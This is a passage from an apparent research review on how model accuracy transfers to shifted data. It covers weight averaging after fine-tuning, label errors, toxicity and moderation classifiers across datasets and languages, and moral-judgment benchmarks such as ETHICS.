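The difference in logits is zero whenever effective robustness is zero, and it doesn't shrink just because accuracy is close to 100%, though it does become noisier there. Its standard error from sampling is roughly 1/√(np(1 - p)) for a test with n examples and OOD accuracy p. With 10,000 images, that is 0.02 logits at 70% accuracy and 0.07 at 98%. The choice of logits is partly a convention. Andreassen and colleagues found that the probit scale fitted their ImageNet models almost as well, with an r² of 0.995, compared with 0.996 for logits.

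The choice of measure can reverse a result. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, trained image models to copy a pretrained model's attention maps, which record the parts of an image it draws on. Across fifteen runs, the ratio of OOD to ID accuracy rose with training length (correlation 0.978), but the distance above a fitted line fell. The ratio is a poor substitute for that distance because it rises with ID accuracy even among models exactly on a line. On the illustrative line, the ratio is 0.86 at 80% ID accuracy and 0.96 at 95%.

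### Robustness that peaks and then disappears

Arithmetic alone can shrink an advantage, but it can't reduce it to zero while there is still room above the line. Andreassen and colleagues found that many image models lose their advantage entirely during fine-tuning, even though they still have that room.

The researchers fine-tuned models on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10.1, a replication of its test set, or fine-tuned them on ImageNet and tested them on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. They measured accuracy after every pass through the fine-tuning data. Some of the networks, the Big Transfer (BiT) models, came in several sizes and had been pretrained on ImageNet, a larger version of ImageNet, or JFT, Google's internal collection of about 300 million images. Six other networks had been pretrained on ImageNet alone.

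Effective robustness rose early in fine-tuning, peaked, and then declined. By the time training converged, it was gone on ImageNetV2, but the same model kept some of it on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Models trained from random weights had no significant effective robustness at any point. ID and OOD accuracy both kept rising while effective robustness fell, so the fully trained models were still the better choice for OOD images.

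The pattern appeared with different architectures, learning rates and loss functions, and whether the whole network or only its last layer was trained. The feature-distortion theory of Kumar and colleagues can't explain the loss of the advantage in the last-layer runs, because training only the last layer leaves the pretrained features unchanged. Fitting the last layer closely to ImageNet must therefore be enough to remove the advantage.

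Larger models generally reached higher peaks in effective robustness during fine-tuning. This somewhat supports the claim that size raises effective robustness, but only partway through fine-tuning, and on ImageNetV2 the benefit was gone by the end. One exception was the smallest BiT model, which had its highest peak after pretraining on the smallest dataset.

More varied pretraining data generally raised the peak as well. When Andreassen and colleagues used random fractions of JFT, the peak rose with the amount of data and then levelled off, with the highest value at 32 million images. They suspect that limited training, rather than another ceiling, caused the plateau. Every model had the same number of pretraining steps, so those with more data may not have trained long enough to benefit from it. An extra round of training on a narrower dataset lowered the peak. BiT models pretrained on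 the larger ImageNet and then trained on the standard one peaked about a point lower on CIFAR-10.1 than models that skipped the second step.

At its peak effective robustness, a model correctly classified different images than ordinary models did. Of the images that every ordinary ImageNet model in the comparison got wrong, which made up 4.8% of the test set, the most accurate effectively robust model classified 237 (10%) correctly, and zero-shot CLIP about 8%. Guessing among the 1,000 classes would get about 0.1% right. The 237 images came from 198 classes, and Andreassen and colleagues saw no pattern in them. The result fits Mania and Sra's account, in which models stay near a line because the same examples are hard for all of them. But unusual predictions aren't enough to put a model above the line, since CLIP's predictions remained fairly unusual after fine-tuning had removed nearly all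 its effective robustness.

Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to keep the advantage at high accuracy:

- They mixed pretraining images into the fine-tuning data, a method called a replay buffer, to stop the model forgetting its earlier task. By the time a ResNet-18 model reached 92% on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy had fallen from 69% to 39%. The replay buffer kept it at 63%, but effective robustness was no higher.
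- They matched CIFAR-10's classes to ImageNet's so that the model could keep its pretrained last layer. This made no significant difference by the end of fine-tuning, with or without a replay buffer.
- They trained on harder examples. Using only the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images raised effective robustness but lowered final accuracy. Starting with all the images and gradually removing the easy ones gave high accuracy without the extra robustness.

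The replay buffer's failure is the most informative, because it shows that a model can retain most of its ability on its original task and still lose its effective robustness.

### Averaging the weights

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, had more success by changing the model after fine-tuning. Their method, WiSE-FT, keeps a copy of the zero-shot model's weights θ₀, fine-tunes the model to get new weights θ₁, and then averages the two:

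θ(α) = (1 - α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁.

Setting α = 0 gives the zero-shot model, and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the new data. The result is a single network, so running it takes no more compute than running either original.

It is surprising that averaging the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models works, because averaging two networks trained separately from random starting points usually produces one no better than chance. Fine-tuning from a shared starting point seems to keep the two sets of weights close enough that accuracy stays high at every point between them. The case where only the last layer has changed helps explain the benefit, because averaging the weights is then the same as averaging the two models' outputs. The two models make different mistakes. The fine-tuned model is more confident on ImageNet and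 the zero-shot model is more confident on most of the shifted images, so the averaged output tends to follow whichever model is better on that kind of image.

The next table shows their results for a large CLIP model on ImageNet and five natural shifts: ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and ImageNet Sketch, which contains drawings. The last two columns are calculated from the ImageNet and ImageNetV2 scores, using the line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted.

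| CLIP model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Average of five shifts | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 | Logit residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 70.5% | 73.4% | +5.8 points | 0.27 |
| Last layer fine-tuned | 85.2% | 75.8% | 72.6% | +0.3 | 0.02 |
| Last layer fine-tuned, then averaged | 83.7% | 76.3% | 75.9% | +2.8 | 0.15 |
| All layers fine-tuned | 86.2% | 76.8% | 68.6% | -0.1 | 0.00 |
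| All layers fine-tuned, then averaged | 86.8% | 79.5% | 76.9% | +1.8 | 0.11 |

Averaging after full fine-tuning improved accuracy by 0.6 points on ImageNet and 8.3 points on the shifted images. On six other shifts, including satellite and wildlife images, it raised OOD accuracy by 1.7 to 23.2 points over ordinary fine-tuning and lowered ID accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

Training settings alone can also change OOD accuracy substantially. Wortsman and colleagues found two learning rates that produced models with accuracies 0.3 points apart on ImageNet but as much as 8 points apart on shifted images. A developer who chose between those models by ID accuracy could easily pick the one with lower OOD accuracy. Penalizing movement away from the zero-shot weights did not match WiSE-FT, though a running average of the weights during training came close.

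Later work suggests that a simple average of two models can be improved on. *Model soups* (2022) averaged several fine-tuned versions of a CLIP model and got combinations of ID and OOD accuracy that WiSE-FT could not reach with any α. Averaging the resulting model with the original weights helped further.

### How much of the loss is arithmetic

The two kinds of limit can be separated for CLIP on ImageNetV2. If the fully fine-tuned model had kept the zero-shot model's residual of 0.27 logits, its effective robustness would have been 4.4 points, down from 5.8. Arithmetic therefore accounts for about a quarter of the total fall, and fine-tuning for the rest. The averaged model recovered about 40% of the original residual, so the loss was partly reversible. These figures are rough because the line and the scores come from different studies.

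When zero-shot models improve without fine-tuning, the decline in their effective robustness can be almost purely arithmetic. *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning* (Pham, Dai and colleagues, 2021) introduced BASIC, a model built on the same principle as CLIP, with up to 3 billion parameters and 6.6 billion captioned images. It scored 85.7% on ImageNet and 80.6% on ImageNetV2 without fine-tuning on ImageNet. By the same fitted line, its effective robustness is 4.4 points, compared with 5.9 for the zero-shot CLIP scores that Pham and colleagues report, but the logit residuals are almost identical, at 0.26 and 0.27.

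BASIC is about as accurate on ImageNet as the fully fine-tuned CLIP model, which has no effective robustness on ImageNetV2. BASIC does have effective robustness, so high accuracy does not rule it out. In 2021 Andreassen and colleagues reported that no known model combined effective robustness with the highest accuracies, but BASIC came close within months.

Pham and colleagues extended the trend among zero-shot models and predicted that a model scoring about 91% on ImageNet would do equally well on the shifted images. That prediction depends partly on ImageNet-R, where their model BASIC scored 95.7%. BASIC averaged 81.2% on the other four shifts, 4.5 points below its ImageNet accuracy. When they trained it further on labelled ImageNet images, its accuracy rose on ImageNet but fell on most of the shifts. In the most extreme case, it gained 3 points on ImageNet and lost 8.3 on ImageNet-R.

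Shi and colleagues' objection to using ImageNet as the ID test for CLIP applies here too. If that choice exaggerates the zero-shot model's effective robustness, fine-tuning on ImageNet removes a false advantage along with any real one. This could explain some of the loss of effective robustness on ImageNetV2, where full fine-tuning raised CLIP's accuracy from 70.5% to 76.8%. But it can't explain the drops in accuracy on the other four shifts, which ranged from 3.0 points on ImageNet Sketch to 12.3 on ImageNet-A, because the choice of ID test doesn't affect a model's OOD accuracy.

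### Evidence from language models

No study of language models seems to have fully repeated the experiment of Andreassen and colleagues, with a fitted line and a measurement at each stage of fine-tuning. Awadalla and colleagues saw a similar decline in effective robustness as question-answering models received more training examples, but they compared separate training runs.

Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) came closer in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* by testing language models repeatedly during supervised fine-tuning. On the card game from Chu and colleagues' study, OOD accuracy peaked early and then fell, while ID accuracy kept rising. They saw the same pattern when they trained Qwen2.5 models on a general set of worked solutions. The ID average below covers six mathematics tests, and the OOD average covers six tests in other areas, such as science, truthfulness and following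 instructions.

| Model | Stage | ID average | OOD average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | OOD peak | 59.7 | 55.3 |
| 7 billion parameters | End of supervised fine-tuning | 62.5 | 51.1 |
| 7 billion parameters | After reinforcement learning | 62.9 | 54.6 |
| 3 billion parameters | OOD peak | 48.5 | 46.4 |
| 3 billion parameters | End of supervised fine-tuning | 51.0 | 42.0 |
| 3 billion parameters | After reinforcement learning | 50.8 | 43.6 |

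This decline can't be an arithmetic artifact, because OOD accuracy itself fell and scores near 50% leave plenty of room for improvement. The fall may be exaggerated, though, because Jin and colleagues picked the peak by its OOD score, which favours a stage that did well by luck. The losses were also uneven. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 9.2 points on following instructions and 7.5 on truthfulness, but only 1.1 on graduate-level science questions. An early peak isn't inevitable either, since Ren and colleagues often saw OOD scores fall first and then recover with longer training.

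Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried weight averaging on language models in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*. During supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, small Gemma and Qwen models became more likely to solve a problem on a single attempt. But their attempts also became more alike, so the chance that at least one of many attempts would succeed soon began to fall. Averaging the weights of a late version of the model with those of one from the start of fine-tuning improved both measures. When the Gemma model made many attempts and then selected one answer, the averaged version scored 5 to 7% higher on a set of competition problems.

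These tests mostly used the same kind of problem as the training data, so they show that weight averaging works in language models but not that it restores effective robustness. *Cordyceps@LT-EDI* (2023) used the same technique to combine classifiers of homophobic and transphobic text, and reports the mixing weight with the best validation score for each language, which is also a measure of performance on familiar data. The most direct test would be to apply WiSE-FT to the question-answering models above and see whether they rise above the line on the Reddit and Amazon questions.

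### Wrong labels and human disagreement

Errors in a test set's labels can make a model look as if it has stopped improving. If 5% of the labels in an OOD test are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%. Suppose the same model scores 99% on an ID test with few label errors. The illustrative line predicts 98.2% OOD accuracy, so the model's effective robustness would be -3.2 points even though it made no mistakes on the OOD test.

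Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues found in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020) that people do equally well on the ImageNet and ImageNetV2 test sets, so label errors don't explain models' drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2.

In some language tests, label errors have had a large effect on scores. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models choose which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence, such as whether "bank" means a riverside or an institution. On the original labels, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 all scored between 85.2% and 85.6%, which looked like a ceiling. Against corrected labels, the same answers scored between 94.9% and 95.6%. SANDWiCH, a specialised system trained on labelled examples, fell from 86.6% to 85.2%, which took it from slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 to 10.4 points behind.

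GPT-5.5 helped select the labels for the latest round of expert review, which could have favoured it, but Claude Fable 5 came out after that selection and gained almost as much. A model trained on similar labels may learn their mistakes and not be marked down when the test labels contain the same ones, so label errors can hide the advantage of a model that learned the task another way.

Bad labels do not necessarily explain all of a strong model's remaining errors, however. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised examples from fifteen benchmarks to remove errors and ambiguity. Leading models of the time still failed some elementary mathematics problems.

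Correcting labels helps only when an item has a right answer. Philippov and colleagues' three expert reviewers agreed only moderately on the hardest word-sense items, with a kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. When the researchers merged senses that people could not reliably tell apart, the best models reached 98.7%.

People disagree at least as much about whether a comment is toxic. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) cites agreement scores, on similar scales, of 0.5 for comments on Wikipedia discussion pages and 0.25 for tweets. Some of the disagreement is only apparent. In *ToxiREX* (2026), annotators chose identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. Agreement rose to at least 72% on every question after they corrected mistakes and counted different answers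 as agreement if they considered them equally correct. Most of the remaining disagreement came from different readings of the same comment.

This kind of disagreement limits accuracy and can also create a gap between scores on two tests. Suppose each label is one randomly chosen person's answer to a yes-or-no question, and people either all agree or split 60 to 40. If 30% of the items in the ID test are split, a model that always gives the majority answer scores 88%. If 60% are split in the OOD test, it scores 76%, a drop of 12 points with no avoidable errors. A second randomly chosen person would drop further, from 85.6% to 71.2%. Comparing human scores on the two tests would therefore reveal the cause of the gap.

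## Detecting harmful text from new sources

Toxicity detection is a good first test of whether these patterns extend to judgments of value. It is an ordinary classification task, so researchers can measure ID and OOD accuracy, but the labels record what people consider harmful. Toxicity classifiers lose a lot of accuracy on text from new sources, and a much larger model loses nearly as much as a small one. Some of the loss has little to do with unfamiliar text, because datasets also differ in how much harmful text they contain and in how harmful text is defined, and either difference can lower a classifier's score.

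### The BOSS benchmark

*Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced BOSS, a benchmark that covers toxicity detection and four other tasks. Each task has one large, varied dataset for training and three out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets for testing. The OOD datasets had to come from different sources, differ in meaning from the training dataset, and cause a large drop in a fine-tuned model's score. Yuan, Chen and colleagues compared meanings using SimCSE, a model that turns each text into a list of numbers.

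| Task | ID dataset | OOD datasets | Relation between ID and OOD scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon reviews | DynaSent, SemEval (tweets), SST (film reviews) | Linear |
| Toxicity | Civil Comments (online comments) | AdvCivil (altered comments), Implicit Hate (tweets), ToxiGen (machine-written statements) | Linear, but negative for AdvCivil |
| Inference | MNLI | ANLI (adversarial), ContractNLI (legal), WANLI (written by people and a model together) | V-shaped |
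| Finding names of people, places and so on | Few-NERD (Wikipedia) | CoNLL (Reuters), E-NER (legal), WNUT (social media) | Linear |
| Question answering | SQuAD | AdvQA (adversarial), NewsQA (CNN), SearchQA (quiz clues) | Piecewise linear |

Yuan and colleagues chose the BOSS datasets partly for their difficulty, so the results show how classifiers do under hard shifts, which may not be typical ones. A T5 model trained on Civil Comments scored 87.2% on other comments from that dataset, 85.0% on OLID, a set of tweets, and 80.4% on posts from the white-supremacist forum Stormfront. They rejected OLID because it was too similar to Civil Comments, and they rejected Stormfront because the shift was too easy. The model averaged 79.0% on the four datasets they rejected and 63.4% on the three they kept. A dataset could also qualify as hard because its labels followed a different standard.

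### Three patterns

To get models with a wide range of ID scores, Yuan and colleagues varied the size of the T5 and DeBERTa models, the length of training, the number of examples and the number of weights trained.

OOD scores rose with ID scores along straight lines on sentiment, name-finding and two of the three toxicity pairs. Each sentiment plot has two lines, a shallow one that mostly fits the smallest T5 models and a steeper one, starting at about 85% ID accuracy, for the larger models.

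On question answering, OOD scores rose slowly with ID scores up to a turning point, then quickly. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models first learn shortcuts that work only on the training data and learn the task itself later. Plotting raw scores could also explain part of the bend. If the relationship is linear in logits, such as logit β(x) = logit(x) - 2, where x is ID accuracy and β(x) is OOD accuracy, raising ID accuracy from 50% to 70% raises OOD accuracy by 12 points, and raising it from 70% to 90% raises OOD accuracy by 31 points.

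On natural language inference, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose, then recovered. The proposed explanation is that models of middling ability get better at a "distractor task", such as checking whether two sentences share words, while stronger models learn to ignore it. A comparison of model sizes on inference could therefore favor either the smaller or the larger model, depending on which side of the turning point the models are. Yuan and colleagues removed outlying points by hand before fitting the lines, so all of these patterns look somewhat tidier than the data.

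### Why one toxicity line slopes down

AdvCivil is the only one of the fifteen OOD datasets on which higher ID accuracy consistently went with lower OOD accuracy. Its shift is adversarial rather than natural. Yuan and colleagues added typos and distracting sentences to comments from Civil Comments, and three annotators then removed examples that no longer made sense or fitted their labels, leaving 823.

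Their explanation is that models raise their ID accuracy partly by relying on spurious correlations, which are features that accompany a label in the training data without being the reason for it. The alterations keep a comment's meaning but break these correlations, so accuracy falls most for the models that rely on them most.

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports a related trade-off on unaltered text. The researchers divided comments from the same source by label and by the group mentioned, such as Christians or men, and measured accuracy on the lowest-scoring subset. When they fine-tuned a very small BERT model, overall accuracy and accuracy on the lowest-scoring subset peaked at different points in training. There was almost no trade-off when they trained only a linear classifier on the frozen model's features.

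The AdvCivil results may have a simpler explanation, because the scores of two prompted models suggest that AdvCivil has a much larger share of toxic text than Civil Comments. T0-3B scored 10.6% on Civil Comments and 80.9% on AdvCivil, while LLaMA-7B, given worked examples, scored 89.7% and 20.2%. The two scores on each dataset add up to about 100%, as they would if T0-3B called nearly everything toxic and LLaMA-7B called nearly everything benign. In that case, about 10% of Civil Comments and 80% of AdvCivil are toxic.

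Let t be the share of toxic texts in a dataset, s the share of toxic texts that a model flags, and q the share of benign texts that it passes. Then

accuracy = t · s + (1 - t) · q.

Suppose a model starts to flag less text, so that q rises by 10 points and s falls by 10. Its accuracy rises by 8 points on Civil Comments and falls by 6 on AdvCivil, even though it is no better or worse at telling harmful text from harmless text.

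The same arithmetic may explain the ordinary lines for Implicit Hate and ToxiGen. It implies that about 38% of Implicit Hate and somewhat over 40% of ToxiGen are toxic, so the model less likely to label text toxic would gain about 2 points on each. Yuan and colleagues did find shallow upward lines on both datasets. The weakest models scored higher on the OOD data than on the ID data, as would a model that called everything toxic.

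A straight line between two toxicity datasets is therefore weak evidence that skill at recognising harm transfers. On Implicit Hate, the fine-tuned model's accuracy is 63.8%, barely above the roughly 62% from labelling every tweet benign. On ToxiGen, its accuracy is 68.8%, about 10 points higher than labelling everything benign would give, so some skill carries over. Plotting s and q separately would show how much of each line comes from the mix of labels.

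### Fine-tuned and prompted models on BOSS

Yuan and colleagues also compared small fine-tuned models with larger prompted ones. In each cell below, the first score is for the small model, fine-tuned on the ID dataset, and the second is for GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model, used zero-shot. The scores are accuracies for the first three tasks and F1 for the last two.

| Task | ID | OOD | OOD | OOD |
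|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon: 90.9, 85.6 | DynaSent: 47.4, 74.5 | SemEval: 49.9, 68.3 | SST: 75.2, 77.0 |
| Toxicity | Civil Comments: 87.2, 76.1 | AdvCivil: 57.5, 80.6 | Implicit Hate: 63.8, 52.7 | ToxiGen: 68.8, 72.8 |
| Inference | MNLI: 89.4, 68.8 | ANLI: 36.2, 46.8 | ContractNLI: 37.1, 50.8 | WANLI: 63.3, 49.0 |
| Finding names | Few-NERD: 79.9, 36.5 | CoNLL: 69.1, 51.4 | E-NER: 48.0, 30.3 | WNUT: 45.5, 33.4 |
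| Question answering | SQuAD: 93.1, 81.2 | AdvQA: 51.2, 50.5 | NewsQA: 63.8, 47.7 | SearchQA: 37.5, 64.4 |

The fine-tuned models won on all five ID datasets, and GPT-3.5-turbo won on eight of the fifteen OOD ones. Its advantage was clearest on sentiment, where it led by 27 points on DynaSent. The toxicity results were mixed, and the margins are uncertain because the first version of the paper prints two sets of scores for the small model. With the first set, GPT-3.5-turbo was 4 points ahead on ToxiGen and 11 points behind on Implicit Hate. With the second, it was 7 points ahead and 10 points behind. GPT-3.5-turbo may also have seen some of the test data in pretraining, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge.

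The comparison changes both the model's size and how it is used. The 3-billion-parameter T5, fine-tuned on all of Civil Comments, is a better test of size. It scored 60.8% on AdvCivil, 63.1% on Implicit Hate and 70.6% on ToxiGen, within about 3 points of the much smaller T5 on every set. Five training methods meant to improve robustness did not help consistently either.

GPT-3.5-turbo seems to have a lower threshold for calling a comment toxic than the people who labelled Civil Comments. It misclassified 24% of the comments in that dataset. If only about 10% are toxic, at least 14% of all the comments must be labelled benign but flagged by the model. A low threshold would help on AdvCivil, which is mostly toxic, so the model's 23-point lead there is not clear evidence of robustness. Including worked examples in the prompt did not reliably correct the threshold. When the examples were labelled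 comments from Civil Comments, the model's score on that dataset fell to 60.2%.

### When datasets define harm differently

GPT-3.5-turbo was prompted only to judge whether a text was "benign" or "toxic". Tweets in the Implicit Hate dataset were originally labeled explicit hate, implicit hate or no hate, and Yuan and colleagues converted the first two labels to "toxic" and the third to "benign". A crude insult to a politician is toxic in the everyday sense but usually isn't hate speech, so flagging it would usually count as an error under the converted labels. In HSOL, another candidate dataset, they counted both hate speech and merely offensive tweets as toxic. The same insult would be toxic there, so a classifier given only the text could not match the labels in both datasets.

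Such changes in labelling standard are common in hate speech research. *xList-Hate* (2026) notes that legal, institutional and scholarly definitions differ in scope and strictness, and that datasets inherit these differences through their instructions to annotators. It also attributes poor transfer to classifiers learning shortcuts specific to their training data. More varied training data might fix the shortcuts but couldn't resolve a disagreement about definitions.

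One way to start separating the causes is to train a second model on the new source. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* pairs the usual gap, which it calls the source drop, with a second measure:

target drop = accuracy of a model trained on the new source - accuracy of the transferred model, both on the new source.

Suppose a model scores 87% on the forum it was trained on and 64% on another, a source drop of 23 points. If a model trained on the second forum scores only 70% there, the target drop is 6 points, and the other 17 points reflect a harder test. Across more than 14,000 shifts in seven language tasks, large source drops were often due to harder tests. The target drop removes the effect of hard or inconsistently labelled items, but it still includes any difference in labelling standard between the forums, since the second model learns the second forum's standard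 along with its vocabulary.

Some classifiers still do well across several datasets. In *PersonaHate* (2026), the best of the classifiers trained on synthetic hate speech scored above 70% F1 on three of four benchmarks with different labelling schemes. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful texts that are flagged. High F1 scores are easier to reach when harmful text is common. For example, flagging every post would score 75% on a dataset where 60% of posts are hateful. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) instead trains one language model on instructions built from many hate-speech datasets. In tests that included new sources and languages, the model matched and often beat the best specialised classifiers.

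### Applying a platform's own rules

A moderator usually has a written policy, which makes the labelling standard explicit. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested whether models could apply the policy of the social network Bluesky. They labelled 4,000 posts, and two of the researchers agreed closely on which were unsafe (kappa 0.81). But they judged that about 16% of the posts labelled by Bluesky's own system were safe.

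On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, Gemini 3.5 scored an F1 of 0.60 with the full policy in its prompt, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's system. Detailed rules about what each label covers and excludes roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%, so much of the over-flagging came from a lack of information about the standard. For Gemini 3.5, examples of earlier decisions worked about as well as written rules but cost about three times as much.

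Llama Guard, which Meta fine-tuned to detect unsafe prompts and responses, did much worse. Its F1 was 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was fine-tuned from, and giving it the full policy did not close the gap. This is the clearest case here of fine-tuning on one standard of harm making a model worse at applying another. Llama Guard was trained on conversations with an assistant, so the type of text was also new to it, but a model that could follow a new policy should have improved more when given one.

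Model size did not determine the ranking. Gemma 4, an open-weight model with 31 billion parameters, scored 0.52 on the random posts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 0.41. Only 27 of those posts were unsafe, so classifying a few posts differently would change the scores noticeably. On posts that Bluesky had already flagged, where harmful content was common, all four main models scored 0.92.

Explicit rules did not remove every disagreement. When Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 gave a post the same label, they cited similar parts of the policy. The rank correlation between how often each model cited the various rules was 0.82 on these posts, but 0.58 on posts they labeled differently. On posts that Gemma 4 called rude and Qwen3.5 called safe, Gemma 4 more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen3.5 the exceptions to it. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision, but human moderators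 could disagree in the same way over the same text.

Dedicated safety classifiers give similar evidence about the effect of size. In *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the company Astroware AI reports an average F1 over seven tests of harmful prompts of 90.9 for its classifier with 0.8 billion parameters and 92.0 for the one with 4 billion. The smaller one beat other open classifiers with up to 27 billion parameters. Astroware AI credits its training data, which pair each type of harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. It also concluded that most of the harmful prompts its models seemed to miss were mislabeled in the benchmark. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but if it is right, the models miss far fewer harmful prompts than the benchmark indicates.

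### Harm in other languages

When a classifier is tested on a new language, the definition of harm often changes too. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) gives the definitions used in hate-speech datasets in several languages. The definition for an Urdu dataset includes profanity and insults aimed at individuals, while the one for a Spanish dataset covers only speech that denigrates people for belonging to a group. A classifier trained on the Spanish data could miss many posts labeled harmful in the Urdu data, even if it processed Urdu perfectly.

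Merging labels makes datasets easier to combine but hides differences in what they count as hate. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) reduces the labels in sixteen datasets in four languages to "hate" and "neutral". In three of them, posts that are merely offensive count as hate, and the paper cautions readers to consider this when comparing scores.

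In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by putting the same requests into eight languages. They collected false claims from fact-checkers in eight regions and turned them into 440 requests for articles that present the claims as true. Filling in the names of countries, politicians and so on gave 669,280 prompts. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each of three generations of Llama Guard flagged as unsafe.

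| Classifier | Urdu | Arabic | English | Nepali | French | Turkish | Farsi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 0.7 | 5.5 | 4.2 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 10.2 | 5.0 | 6.1 | 4.0 | 8.3 | 7.6 | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.3 | 46.7 | 42.6 | 42.2 | 37.8 | 33.8 | 31.9 | 9.1 |

Khan and colleagues attribute the jump between the second and third generations mainly to a new category in the third, defamation. Both generations have 8 billion parameters, so size does not explain the jump. Many of the prompts that the third generation still failed to flag fit none of its categories, such as a false claim that full-time jobs fell throughout Joe Biden's presidency. Much of the shortfall in English therefore reflects what Meta trained the classifier to count as harmful.

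That can't explain why Llama Guard 3 flagged less than a quarter as many prompts in Igbo as in English, because the requests and the categories were the same. Khan and colleagues suggest that it had too little Igbo training data. Scarce data may not hurt every language equally, because Llama Guard 3 flagged more prompts in Urdu than in English. But all the prompts asked for misinformation, so the classifier could have either detected more of these requests in Urdu or been more likely to flag any Urdu text.

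## Moral judgments on harder and reworded cases

Leading language models of 2025 answer simple questions of right and wrong with more than 90% accuracy, but their verdicts often change when someone retells the same case or asks about it differently. Some researchers test models on the hardest cases in a dataset, while others reword the same cases. Larger models generally get more of the hard cases right, but they give steadier verdicts only in some model families and under some kinds of changes.

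### The ETHICS dataset

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, published ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples in five parts.

| Part | What the model must judge | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | Whether a reason for treating someone differently, or for deserving something, is reasonable | 6.3% |
| Deontology | Whether an excuse for refusing a request, or a duty attached to a role, is reasonable | 6.3% |
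| Virtue ethics | Whether a person in a scenario shows a given character trait | 8.2% |
| Utilitarianism | Which of two situations is more pleasant | 50% |
| Commonsense morality | Whether the narrator clearly did something wrong | 50% |

Guessing scores poorly on the first three parts because a model gets credit for a group of related items only if it classifies all of them correctly. One group in the justice part gives four reasons for deserving community service instead of jail, including having stolen only a candy bar and being white.

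Hendrycks and colleagues wanted clear-cut cases rather than dilemmas. Breaking into a building, for example, counts as wrong, although a firefighter might have a good reason to do it. For justice, deontology and the short commonsense scenarios, five people relabelled each example, and it stayed in only if at least four agreed. The long commonsense stories come from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. Each story had at least 100 votes, with at least 95% on one side. Disagreement among people should therefore limit scores much less here than it does on toxicity.

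The dataset has a normal Test set and an adversarially filtered Hard Test set. The next table gives each model's average over the five parts. GPT-3 worked from a few examples in its prompt, while the other models trained on the ETHICS training examples. The word-averaging model ignores word order. The last column is

share kept = (Hard Test score - 24.2) / (Test score - 24.2),

where 24.2 is the average score from guessing.

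| Model | Test | Hard Test | Gap | Share of above-chance score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word averaging | 33.5 | 22.2 | 11.3 | -22% |
| BERT-base | 51.6 | 24.0 | 27.6 | -1% |
| BERT-large | 56.1 | 27.7 | 28.4 | 11% |
| RoBERTa-large | 68.0 | 44.1 | 23.9 | 45% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 71.0 | 47.9 | 23.1 | 51% |
| GPT-3, few-shot | 39.3 | 32.3 | 7.0 | 54% |

### How the measure changes the ranking

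GPT-3's score fell by far the least between the normal Test and the Hard Test, but it was only 15.1 points above chance on the normal Test, so it had little room to fall. GPT-3 and ALBERT kept about the same share of their above-chance scores, 54% and 51%. ALBERT scored much higher on the Hard Test, with 47.9 to GPT-3's 32.3.

GPT-3's average also combines very uneven results. About three-quarters of its above-chance score on the Hard Test comes from utilitarianism and commonsense morality. It scored 66.0% on the hard commonsense questions, better than any of the fine-tuned models, but 9.5% on the hard virtue questions, barely above chance.

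Only the two BERT models allow a clean comparison by size. RoBERTa-large had about ten times as much pretraining data as BERT-large, and ALBERT-xxlarge, despite its name, has fewer parameters than BERT-large because its layers share weights. From BERT-base to BERT-large, the Hard Test score rose by 3.7 points and the share kept rose from about zero to 11%, but the gap grew by 0.8 points. The Hard Test score and the share kept both rose much more from BERT-large to RoBERTa-large, which fits the earlier evidence that pretraining data matters more than size. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested GPT-3 models from 2.7 to 175 billion parameters and found that average scores rose slowly with size.

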